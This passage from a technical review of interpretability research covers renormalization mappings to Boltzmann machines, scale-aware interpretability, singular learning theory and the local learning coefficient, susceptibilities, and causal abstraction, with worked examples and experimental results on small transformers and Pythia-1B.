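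The physicist Leo Kadanoff had developed an approximate method called *variational renormalization*, which also has visible and hidden spins. A function T(v,h), with adjustable parameters, couples the original spins to a smaller number of coarse ones. Summing over the original spins gives the Hamiltonian H′ of the coarse ones:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

Mehta and Schwab connect the two methods with a single equation:

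T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v)

Here H(v) is the Hamiltonian that describes the data. Substituting this T into the equation above cancels H(v) and leaves Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h)), which is proportional to the probability that the RBM gives to the hidden configuration h. The coarse-grained spins and the RBM's hidden units therefore have the same Hamiltonian. The renormalization is exact if

Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

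which physicists call the *trace condition*. In that case, e^(T(v,h)) is the probability of h given v, and the RBM reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly.

The equation holds for any Boltzmann machine and any data because it defines a T for each pair. It relates the terms of renormalization to those of Boltzmann machines but does not show that training finds a useful way to summarize the data. The objectives also differ when an exact solution cannot be found. Kadanoff's method minimizes the difference in *free energy*, −log Z, between the original and coarse systems, while training an RBM minimizes a KL divergence.

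In one of two demonstrations, Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand for the one-dimensional chain. Each layer holds the spins that remain after one more round of removal. The tanh formula gives the weights, so the network needs no training. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that its hidden layers contain no information about half of the visible spins.

For the two-dimensional model, they trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40 × 40 grids slightly above the critical temperature. The architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours. After training, each hidden unit was connected mainly to a compact block of spins in the layer below, and the blocks grew with each layer, as in Kadanoff's picture. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the broad pattern of a grid with 64 times as many spins. However, training included a penalty that pushed weights to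 zero, so each unit had to connect to few others, and in a magnet the most informative small group of spins is usually a group of neighbours.

### A dispute about what counts as renormalization

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that matching free energies does not make a model match its data. They constructed a family of counterexamples. In a simple one, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the model describes this coin jointly with a hidden one. The model can have exactly the right free energy even though its visible coin lands heads three-quarters of the time.

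In their reply, *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that free energy is not enough and said Kadanoff had known this. Their mapping relies on the stricter trace condition, which the counterexamples violate. In the coin example, the sum that should always be 1 is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Schwab and Mehta attributed part of the misunderstanding to a typographical error in their original paper, which had presented the two conditions as equivalent.

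This answers the counterexample, but in a later version Lin and colleagues argued that the trace condition is not enough either. Any two systems that do not interact satisfy it, so a cat would count as a renormalized dog if the two did not interact. de Mello Koch and colleagues make the same point with hidden spins that satisfy the equations of the mapping but summarize nothing, because they are uncorrelated with the visible spins.

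Lin and colleagues' more important objection is that renormalization requires someone to decide beforehand what is relevant. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet chooses which large-scale quantities to preserve, such as its magnetization, whereas an RBM learns from raw data in which no features are marked as signal or noise. They conclude that renormalization resembles supervised learning, in which someone specifies the target. The information bottleneck has the same limitation, because a summary can only be good relative to a chosen target.

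*Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) reviews a scheme that finds the relevant variables by maximizing mutual information, without prior knowledge of the system. The best summary of a block of spins is the one that carries the most information about distant spins. The physicist doesn't have to specify which quantities to preserve, but still has to know which spins are distant from the block.

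### Testing trained stacks

The mapping does not show whether a trained stack removes detail the way renormalization does. De Mello Koch and colleagues tested this on the two-dimensional Ising model, where physicists know the right answers.

They first passed configurations back and forth between the two layers of a trained RBM. Earlier researchers had found that this drives the configurations towards the critical temperature, whereas renormalization drives them away from it. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls as r^(−1/4), and the RBM's configurations reproduced this slow decline. The RBM had captured the magnet's large-scale pattern but not its finer structure, since its configurations did not reproduce the correlations of a quantity built from products of neighbouring spins, which fall much faster, as r^(−2).

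They then compared a stack of RBMs with block averaging, reducing 1,024 spins to 256 and then to 64. As Mehta and Schwab had found, most hidden units correlated with a local patch of spins, although some correlated with more than one.

Temperature provided a stricter test. It is a relevant quantity, so it should roughly double with each step. A separate classifier estimated temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 for the grids produced by three rounds of block averaging. In a trained stack of three RBMs, the temperature jumped after the first layer and then stayed the same. With warmer input, the temperature fell between the second and third layers. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that this calls into question whether each layer performs one step of renormalization.

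The mapping helps explain why a stack trained on locally correlated data might develop nested blocks. It does not predict what each layer will keep, and it gives no upper bound on the harm done by ignoring the rest. It also does not carry over easily to transformers, which predict tokens instead of modelling the joint distribution of their inputs. Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes showed that passing through more layers does not necessarily remove detail.

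### Scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026, twelve researchers from physics, neuroscience and AI safety proposed borrowing questions and design rules from renormalization (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*). They do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in field theory. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

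Greenspan and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of renormalization. *Implicit* renormalization is the coarse-graining a network does during training or use. *Explicit* renormalization is a tool that an analyst applies afterwards, such as an SAE or a method for grouping neurons. Each has a *cutoff*, the finest level of detail it includes. A network's implicit cutoff comes from its limited size, data and training. An analyst chooses the explicit cutoff, for instance by setting the number of entries in an SAE's dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the explicit cutoff should not be finer than the implicit one, or the analyst will describe structure the network never learned.

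An analyst would start with a set of features, a scale on which to order them, a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything left out. Greenspan and colleagues call the property that makes this possible *separation of scales*. If c stands for the coarse features, f and f′ for any two permitted settings of the fine details, and X for the behaviour of interest, it requires that

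|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the acceptable error. This is much stronger than an ordinary ablation result, because it covers the worst combination of fine details and not just a typical one. Suppose that an explanation leaves out 10,000 directions in activation space, each of which can raise or lower an output by 0.001. If their signs are random, the total effect will typically be about 0.1. If an attacker can line them all up, it will be 10. Bushnaq and colleagues met this problem in their longer adversarial searches.

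In many physical systems, short-range interactions prevent small effects from combining in this way across large distances. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous guarantees to cover only toy models and restricted conditions. They suggest testing real networks by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking whether the chosen behaviour stays within its tolerance. Such a test can refute a claimed bound but cannot prove one unless it covers every disturbance.

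The guarantee also depends heavily on the choice of X. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one token in a million and raises the loss there by 10 bits. It adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss, so an analyst who chose average loss as X could discard the mechanism behind it. Greenspan and colleagues warn of a related problem, which is that a quantity can shrink at every step but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Physicists call such a quantity *dangerously irrelevant*. A safety researcher would therefore need to choose an X that measures the dangerous behaviour directly.

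Greenspan and colleagues are more cautious about universality. If it held for networks, the important features and their ranking should change little when a network is retrained from a different starting point or on slightly different data. They see no fundamental reason to expect this in general. The evidence from parameter decomposition is mixed at best, since separate runs of the decomposition on the same network found parts that matched only moderately well.

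### The missing ruler

A physicist has to know which spins are neighbours before averaging them. The neurons in a hidden layer have no positions, and reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Distance in the text is also an unreliable way to identify neighbours, because an attention head can connect the first word of a document directly to the last.

Greenspan and colleagues discuss several candidate scales. The most mathematical comes from *kernels*, functions that measure how similarly a network treats two inputs. An analyst can break a kernel down into patterns over the inputs, each with a number called an eigenvalue. For one widely studied kernel, the eigenvalue gives how fast the network learns the pattern during training. The analyst could keep the patterns with large eigenvalues and discard the rest.

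| Candidate scale | Details to discard first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel eigenvalues | Patterns with small eigenvalues | Kernels fully determine a network's behaviour only in certain limits, such as infinite width |
| Noise level in a diffusion model | Textures and edges | Only models trained to remove noise have this scale |
| Length of context | Grammar and single words, before topic and tone | Training does not require a language model to separate these |
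| Size of an SAE's dictionary | Narrow features such as "Einstein", before "scientist" | The analyst imposes the scale |

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are the closest parallel to renormalization. Increasing the noise destroys details in order of size, from fine texture to overall composition. Greenspan and colleagues still consider the parallel incomplete, because a diffusion model learns to approximately reverse the noising process, while renormalization in physics describes how a system at equilibrium looks at different scales.

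Dictionary size is the weakest candidate for a scale, because the pressure for sparsity can cause feature splitting even when the network has no such hierarchy. Greenspan and colleagues say that a single setting such as dictionary size is not what they mean by a scale. They expect the right scale, if there is one, to combine several scales that researchers can now measure.

### Building a distance between neurons

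In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to construct the missing distance. They studied *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only later, quite suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Their network had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 97, that is, to find the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. They trained it 30 times, and every run reached 99% accuracy on new examples between epochs 170 and 182.

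Chen and colleagues treated the sum of each neuron's squared weights as its spin, and the training loss as the energy. The coupling between two neurons measures how much changing one neuron's spin alters the effect of changing the other's on the loss. It is strong when both neurons are active on the same examples and have similar output weights. The researchers then arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together. The closest 2.5% of pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong, on average, as the farthest 2.5%. With the neurons in random order, there was no such difference.

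The method places strongly coupled neurons together by design, which weakens that comparison. A better control would scramble the couplings and then apply the same ordering method. A decline by a factor of 2.1 from one end of the line to the other is also slow compared with the short-range interactions of the Ising model.

With the neurons arranged in a line, Chen and colleagues could merge them in pairs, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. They described the couplings with two numbers, the average strength between immediate neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours. They compared these numbers before and after merging, at 65 combinations of training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), to estimate how a small deviation grows. Deviations in one direction grew by a factor of 1.57 per step, and in the other by 1.62.

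In physics, such factors determine a system's *critical exponents*, the powers that describe how quantities change close to a transition. Chen and colleagues compared the exponents calculated from merging with ones measured directly in training:

| What the exponent describes | From merging | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in loss between runs, before the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| Change in total squared weight, after it | 0.503 | 0.545 |
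| Variation in total squared weight, after it | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| Sharpness of the transition as the modulus grows | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| Response of squared weight to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

All five calculated values agree with the measured ones to within 10%, which is striking for a method with so many approximations. But they all follow from the same two growth factors, so they are not five independent predictions. The first three measured values come from different stretches of training, each covering only about a threefold range of distances from the transition. Physicists usually want a much wider range before they trust an exponent.

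For interpretability, the more important result is that both directions are relevant, meaning that deviations grow whichever way the couplings change. The analysis therefore finds no detail that an explanation could leave out. An irrelevant direction might appear if the couplings were described with more than two numbers. The exponents also don't show whether a network could still perform addition after its neurons were merged.

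Even the label "relevant" depends on a choice of units. Chen and colleagues define a block's spin as the average of its two neurons' values. If they had used the total instead, each merged coupling would be a quarter as large and the growth factors would be about 0.39 and 0.40, making both directions irrelevant. The match with the measured exponents gives some support for using the average, but nothing in the network required that choice beforehand. This problem does not arise in an Ising chain, because every spin is +1 or −1 both before and after a step. Greenspan and colleagues had already pointed out that rescaling in a neural network would have to follow principles that are still unknown.

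## Singular learning theory: how tightly the loss constrains a component

One way to find out which parts of a network matter is to change the trained weights slightly and measure how quickly the loss rises. Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* (SLT) for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues at Timaeus, a research organization, use it to study neural networks. They believe that the shape of the loss around the trained weights reveals a network's internal structure. A large change to the weights that carry out a computation disrupts it unless other weights compensate, but unused weights can change freely.

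### Volume and free directions

In the two-switch network, an engineer can double the input weights and bias of h₁ and halve its output weight without changing what the network computes. The same is true of h₂, so the loss stays constant along at least two directions in the nine-dimensional parameter space. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet calls this freedom *degeneracy*. Different solutions to a task have different kinds of degeneracy, and Murfet describes the trade-offs between them as the heart of the theory.

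The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds that of the trained setting by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number (1 in the simplest cases) and the exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. It therefore takes about λ extra bits to specify a setting that is twice as close to the best loss.

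| Increase in loss | Settings with an increase below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| u² | An interval of width 2√ε | ½ |
| u₁² + … + u_d² | A d-dimensional ball of radius √ε | d/2 |
| (u + v)² | A strip whose width is proportional to √ε | ½ |
| u⁴ | An interval of width 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
| u² + v⁴ | An oval whose area is proportional to ε^(3/4) | ¾ |
| 0 | All settings | 0 |

A classical model in which the data determine all d parameters has an LLC of d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. The third row has two parameters but only one constraint, because an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v. With squared-error loss, the two-switch network has an LLC of at most 3.5, since two of its nine directions are free.

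The LLC does not depend on the parameters' units. If u = 10v, the curvature along v is 100 times the curvature along u, but the exponent is still ½.

### Why Bayesian learning prefers a low LLC

In Bayesian learning, the probability of a region of parameter space depends both on how well its settings fit the data and on how much volume they fill. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For n training examples it is approximately

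F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the best average loss in the region. The second term penalizes solutions that need precise settings, much as minimum description length penalizes long descriptions.

Suppose that two solutions have the same loss but LLCs of 10 and 12. After 1,000 examples, the formula gives odds of 1,000², or a million, to one in favour of the solution with the lower LLC. If the solution with the higher LLC instead has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example, its odds are multiplied by e^(0.01n) after n examples. It is still less probable at 1,000 examples, about equally probable at 1,500 and far more probable at 10,000. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch quite suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate one.

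*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to networks that add two numbers modulo p, using hidden neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron has 3p weights, one of which is redundant, because doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged. Under certain technical conditions, each neuron therefore adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, or 145 when p is 97. A solution that uses fewer distinct neurons then has a lower LLC.

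On this account, grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. Cullen and colleagues found that LLC estimates made from the training data tracked the onset of generalization. They use the theory only to rank the two solutions. The theory does not predict when training will move from one to the other, because it describes Bayesian learning on a growing dataset, not gradient descent on a fixed one.

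### Curvature and sampling

Curvature gives a first approximation to the LLC. If u is a small change to the weights, the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones is about ½uᵀFu, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*. Each eigenvalue of F is the curvature in one direction. If the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the same at all nearby weight settings, the LLC is half that number. The *trace* of F, the sum of its eigenvalues, measures total curvature. One direction with very high curvature can add more to the trace than a thousand with low curvature, but it adds only ½ to the LLC.

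Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space of millions of dimensions. Researchers instead draw random settings w near the trained setting w*, with probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

A larger nβ makes low-loss draws more likely, and a larger γ keeps draws closer to the trained weights. The usual sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent.

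When the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the estimate. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 contribute 0.45, 0.25 and 0.005 respectively. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ. The count depends on where the researcher sets this threshold if the network's curvatures come in all sizes, but the exact settings hardly matter if every direction is either clearly steep or clearly flat.

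The sampler, SGLD, is another source of uncertainty. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that SGLD converges in this use, and that its convergence is hard to judge when the true coefficient is unknown.

### Stages of training and single heads

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC of small transformers during training. One of these models, which Timaeus has studied ever since, has 3 million parameters, two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the LLC curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities and helped show when certain circuits began to form.

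A *refined* LLC measures one component by varying only that component's weights and freezing the rest. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that refined LLCs separated the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. The paper adds that these measurements are easy to repeat for every component and checkpoint but cannot show which computation has changed.

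### Susceptibilities

To connect a component to particular text, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a small change in the training data, such as a slightly larger share of legal text, changes the average rise in loss when that component's weights vary. This measure is modeled on magnetic susceptibility, which is how much a weak magnetic field changes a material's magnetization.

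They do not have to retrain the network, because the response equals a covariance that they can estimate from random draws around the existing weights. For a component C and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only C varies, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, and L is the overall loss. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average and then interpret the sign. They take a negative value to mean that when changes to a head raise the overall loss, they also tend to make the token less likely, so the head helps to predict it (*expression*). They take a positive value to mean that such changes tend to make the token more likely, so the head normally makes it less likely (*suppression*).

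They measured all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The results for the two layers were:

| Component of the variation | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
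| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The heads in a layer therefore respond to most tokens in nearly the same way. The small share of variance that distinguishes them can still be meaningful. For example, the second component contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model and, in the data, repeated sequences with word endings.

Baker and colleagues report that susceptibilities correlate very little with the change in loss after ablation. They take this as a sign that the method provides new information, but it also means that ablation does not independently confirm the token-by-token scores. SAEs provide some support, since half of the clusters that researchers found in the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M, a small language model, matched SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M.

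### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will alter a network, researchers can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is now a matrix with a row for each structural measurement and a column for each training example. They specify the change in structure that they want and use the pseudoinverse of χ to find the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

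They first tried to control the induction circuit. They calculated how strongly each token in the training text was associated with the circuit, and then trained new copies of the 3-million-parameter model with different weights on the loss for those tokens:

| Weight on the selected tokens | Result in four models |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
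| 2 | Earlier formation |
| 4 | Earlier formation, often with three induction heads |

The effect is in the expected direction, because a model not trained on repeated sequences has little pressure to develop a circuit for copying them. It is more interesting that the tokens were selected by their susceptibilities. The most strongly selected tokens included rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance in a document onward.

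In the other experiment, which is a harder test, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting (the *Nested* rule) or by comparing the two counts (*Equal-Count*). The omitted strings reveal which rule it learned, because only Nested rejects them.

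Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the theory predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", would be correct without the last two parentheses. "Almost equal" strings also have two extra parentheses of one kind, but their running total of opening minus closing parentheses is mostly negative. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them does not directly teach a model which rule to use.

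Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

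With more "almost nested" strings, every model learned Equal-Count, as Wang and Murfet predicted. With more "almost equal" strings, the models also shifted in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes in the data, may have been inaccurate for changes this large.

This is good evidence that the measurements help predict which solution training will reach. Predicting the result of a change in training is harder than explaining a finished network. But the researchers already knew both solutions and had trained examples of each. The method also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that a Bayesian posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, and their results support it.

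### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob praises many of these experiments, including those of Baker and colleagues, but argues that they do not confirm SLT. Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data with a fixed number of parameters. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that they apply grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, and real networks have a great many parameters.

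Small changes to the loss can also remove an exact singularity. A loss of u⁴ has an LLC of ¼, but a loss of u⁴ + 0.0001u² has an LLC of ½, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Almost any imperfection in a model of the loss will add such a term. Vaintrob therefore expects that, apart from exact symmetries such as rescaling a neuron, the true limit for a real network is that of an ordinary, non-singular model.

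The singular description can still be useful. In the example, the quadratic term dominates only when the increase in loss is below about 0.00000001. With n examples, the increases that matter are around 1/n, so ¼ is the better value to use with far fewer than 100 million examples. Vaintrob accepts that a simplified singular model can work well when a clear gap separates small effects from much larger ones, but argues that realistic networks often lack this gap.

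Vaintrob's main example is low-rank factorization, in which a network learns two matrices whose product should equal a target matrix. The target's *singular values* measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If some are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero, SLT gives the correct free energy for large datasets. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists this kind of model among those with known learning coefficients, so the mathematics is not in dispute.

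In trained networks, however, most singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 1,000th value is 6.3% of the first and the 2,000th is 4.8%, so there is no natural cutoff for treating values as zero. Vaintrob reports that a singular approximation then fails to predict even how the free energy grows with the amount of data. The post leaves out most of the calculation, and Vaintrob acknowledges that low-rank factorization may be a poor model of learning in general.

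The other example is modular addition, where researchers have predicted the behaviour of some networks with *mean-field theory*, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirmed their predictions. The main term in the free energy comes from this distribution, not from the region around any one singular solution. That term is a numerical integral and need not be rational, whereas an LLC is always rational.

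The formula that Cullen and colleagues derived for addition networks gives the LLC in the limit of vanishing loss differences. It doesn't settle this disagreement, because Vaintrob asks whether a network ever has enough data for that limit to govern what it learns.

Vaintrob would instead describe the successful experiments in thermodynamic terms. The LLC estimate is a kind of heat capacity, and a susceptibility is a measured response. Both can be informative whether or not the loss has a singularity. On this view, researchers can keep their measurements without claiming that SLT explains them.

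Defenders of SLT respond to the general worry about infinite data by arguing that much of the theory is about the difference between the loss on a finite dataset and the expected loss. They add that physicists and statisticians often use formulas that are exact only in a limit, and that experiments have to show where such a formula stops working. The free-energy formula has worked surprisingly well with little data in small models, but defenders accept that its value for large models is an open question. This is a reasonable defence of using the theory as an approximation, but it does not explain the low-rank example. Sceptics also argue that in a network with very many parameters, the terms the formula leaves out could be larger than the ones it keeps.

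### A test against a known circuit

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared the geometry of a pretrained language model with a circuit they had identified by intervention. They studied 144 components of Pythia-1B, its 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, at all 154 published training checkpoints. The task was to predict closing brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )". An ideal program would keep a stack of open brackets and close the most recent one first.

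Ji and colleagues used no geometry when they assigned 26 components to five stages: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading the required bracket type, choosing the matching closing bracket and shaping the final prediction. They tested this account by removing the directions that encode the stack from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of the same number of directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

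To study the geometry, they changed one component's weights at a time and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They kept only changes that barely affected the predictions, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Both correlations also depend on the units used for the weights. Ji and colleagues had scaled each weight's movement to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they used movements of the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56, although the true LLC would be the same in both cases.

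They then asked whether a component's geometry changes at the same time as its causal effect. The table gives median partial rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step:

| Measure of a component | With its own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Fisher matrix | 0.51 | 0.50 |
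| Estimated number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The association for the trace was positive for 97% of components, but it was nearly as strong when each component was paired with the general trend. The trace therefore mostly shows when the whole model is changing and is little help in identifying which component is responsible. Using Shapley values, Ji and colleagues attributed only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, compared with 44% to later parts of the network and 35% to earlier parts.

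The number of constrained directions is closest to what the LLC is meant to measure, and it is more specific to each component. But across the 26 components in the circuit, its correlation with changes in causal effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. For example, if an output is proportional to a single weight, making the output ten times larger makes ablation far more damaging but leaves the LLC at ½.

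Sensitivity to scaling tracks ablation almost perfectly. The two measurements should agree, because reducing a component's output slightly is a mild form of ablation. Scaling has the practical advantage that the researcher doesn't have to choose a replacement for the missing output.

Measuring the loss geometry one component at a time misses backups, just as single ablation does. Ji and colleagues give the example of the function a + b − ab with both parameters set to 1. It behaves like the OR network when parameters are set to 0. If only one parameter varies, the output never changes and the LLC is 0. If both vary, the squared error is u²v², where u and v are their distances from 1, and the LLC is ½.

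The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behave similarly. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (correlation 0.71), but not changes in the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03). A measure designed for pairs of components tracked their joint effects better than chance, with a median correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 on three new batches of data, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

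### Beyond curvature, and beyond the neighbourhood

The LLC differs from a simple count of curved directions only when some directions are flatter than a parabola, as in u⁴, or when curvature varies in a more complicated way. To measure how much this matters in practice, Ji and colleagues calculated each estimate twice, once with the real loss and once with only its quadratic part. At one typical setting, the difference was 0.032% of the estimate. SLT therefore added almost nothing beyond what the Fisher information provides, as long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions.

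The estimates did not settle on a fixed value either. As Ji and colleagues made the sampling more sensitive to small increases in loss, they kept finding more constrained directions, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small. Vaintrob described the same pattern for singular values. The estimated "effective number of parameters" therefore depends on the researcher's settings. This doesn't disprove Watanabe's theorem, which is about the limit.

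Ji and colleagues found that SGLD, the sampler used in most earlier work, did not stay close to the trained weights. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. With standard settings, it typically moved weights by about three or seven times their normal size, depending on the step size, and none of the 48 runs ended in the region where predictions are preserved. At the smaller step size, the sampler also partly retrained the model on the test strings. The average loss often fell below its starting value, which made most of the LLC estimates negative, although a true LLC cannot be negative.

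Other settings, which Ji and colleagues had used in a survey of all the components, had the opposite problem and let the sampler move too far from the trained weights. When they varied the whole model at its final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, about as bad as guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. Nearly all of the movement came from noise. They could keep the sampler nearby by making γ about 700,000, but then the loss no longer affected its samples, which were random draws around the trained weights.

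Even so, the survey's estimates rose during training as the model learned to represent the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46. None of the local measures tracked this. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was almost zero (0.02), so the estimates followed the gradual trend but did not show when individual steps happened. They are better understood as measuring how a network responds to large random disturbances, which fits Vaintrob's view that the useful results come from measurement and not from the theory of singularities. Ji and colleagues tested only one large model on one artificial task, so their results do not show that the sampler strayed as far in the small transformers of the earlier experiments.

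## The case for judging explanations by intervention

Ji and colleagues compared loss geometry with a known circuit in Pythia-1B and judged the geometry by whether it matched the results of interventions. Many researchers would judge every criterion borrowed from another science this way. In their view, an explanation is good if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internals, and no borrowed quantity can replace that test.

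Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, base the argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal evidence. Observing a network supports only claims about associations. Interventions such as ablation support claims about effects over a set of prompts, for example the average change in a token's probability. Counterfactual claims are about what the model would have done on one prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out, and Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

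### Swapping values in a network that adds

*Causal abstraction* turns this view into a formal criterion. Atticus Geiger (not the Geiger who reviewed the information-plane studies) helped to develop it for neural networks. In the method of Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, researchers propose a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a group of neurons, and check that interventions on the two have matching effects:

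τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. If each variable has a separate group of neurons, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6. Copying S from a run on (4, 5, 6) changes S from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

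Now compare two small networks, each with two hidden neurons and the output h₁ + h₂:

| Hidden neurons | Output for (1, 2, 3) | Output after copying h₁ from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x + y, h₂ = z | 6 | 12 |
| h₁ = x, h₂ = y + z | 6 | 9 |

Both networks always add correctly, so we cannot tell them apart by their ordinary outputs. Only the first gives 12 after the swap, as it should if h₁ holds S. If each input is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible combinations of inputs, and so a million such swaps. The first network has to match the algorithm on all of them, and on the corresponding swaps of h₂.

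Suppose the first network also has a third neuron, h₃ = x + y, with an output weight of zero. A probe can read the sum from h₃ perfectly, and h₃ has as much mutual information with the sum as h₁ does. But replacing the value of h₃ with its value from another run never changes the output. Geiger and colleagues use a similar network to argue that probes cannot measure causal roles.

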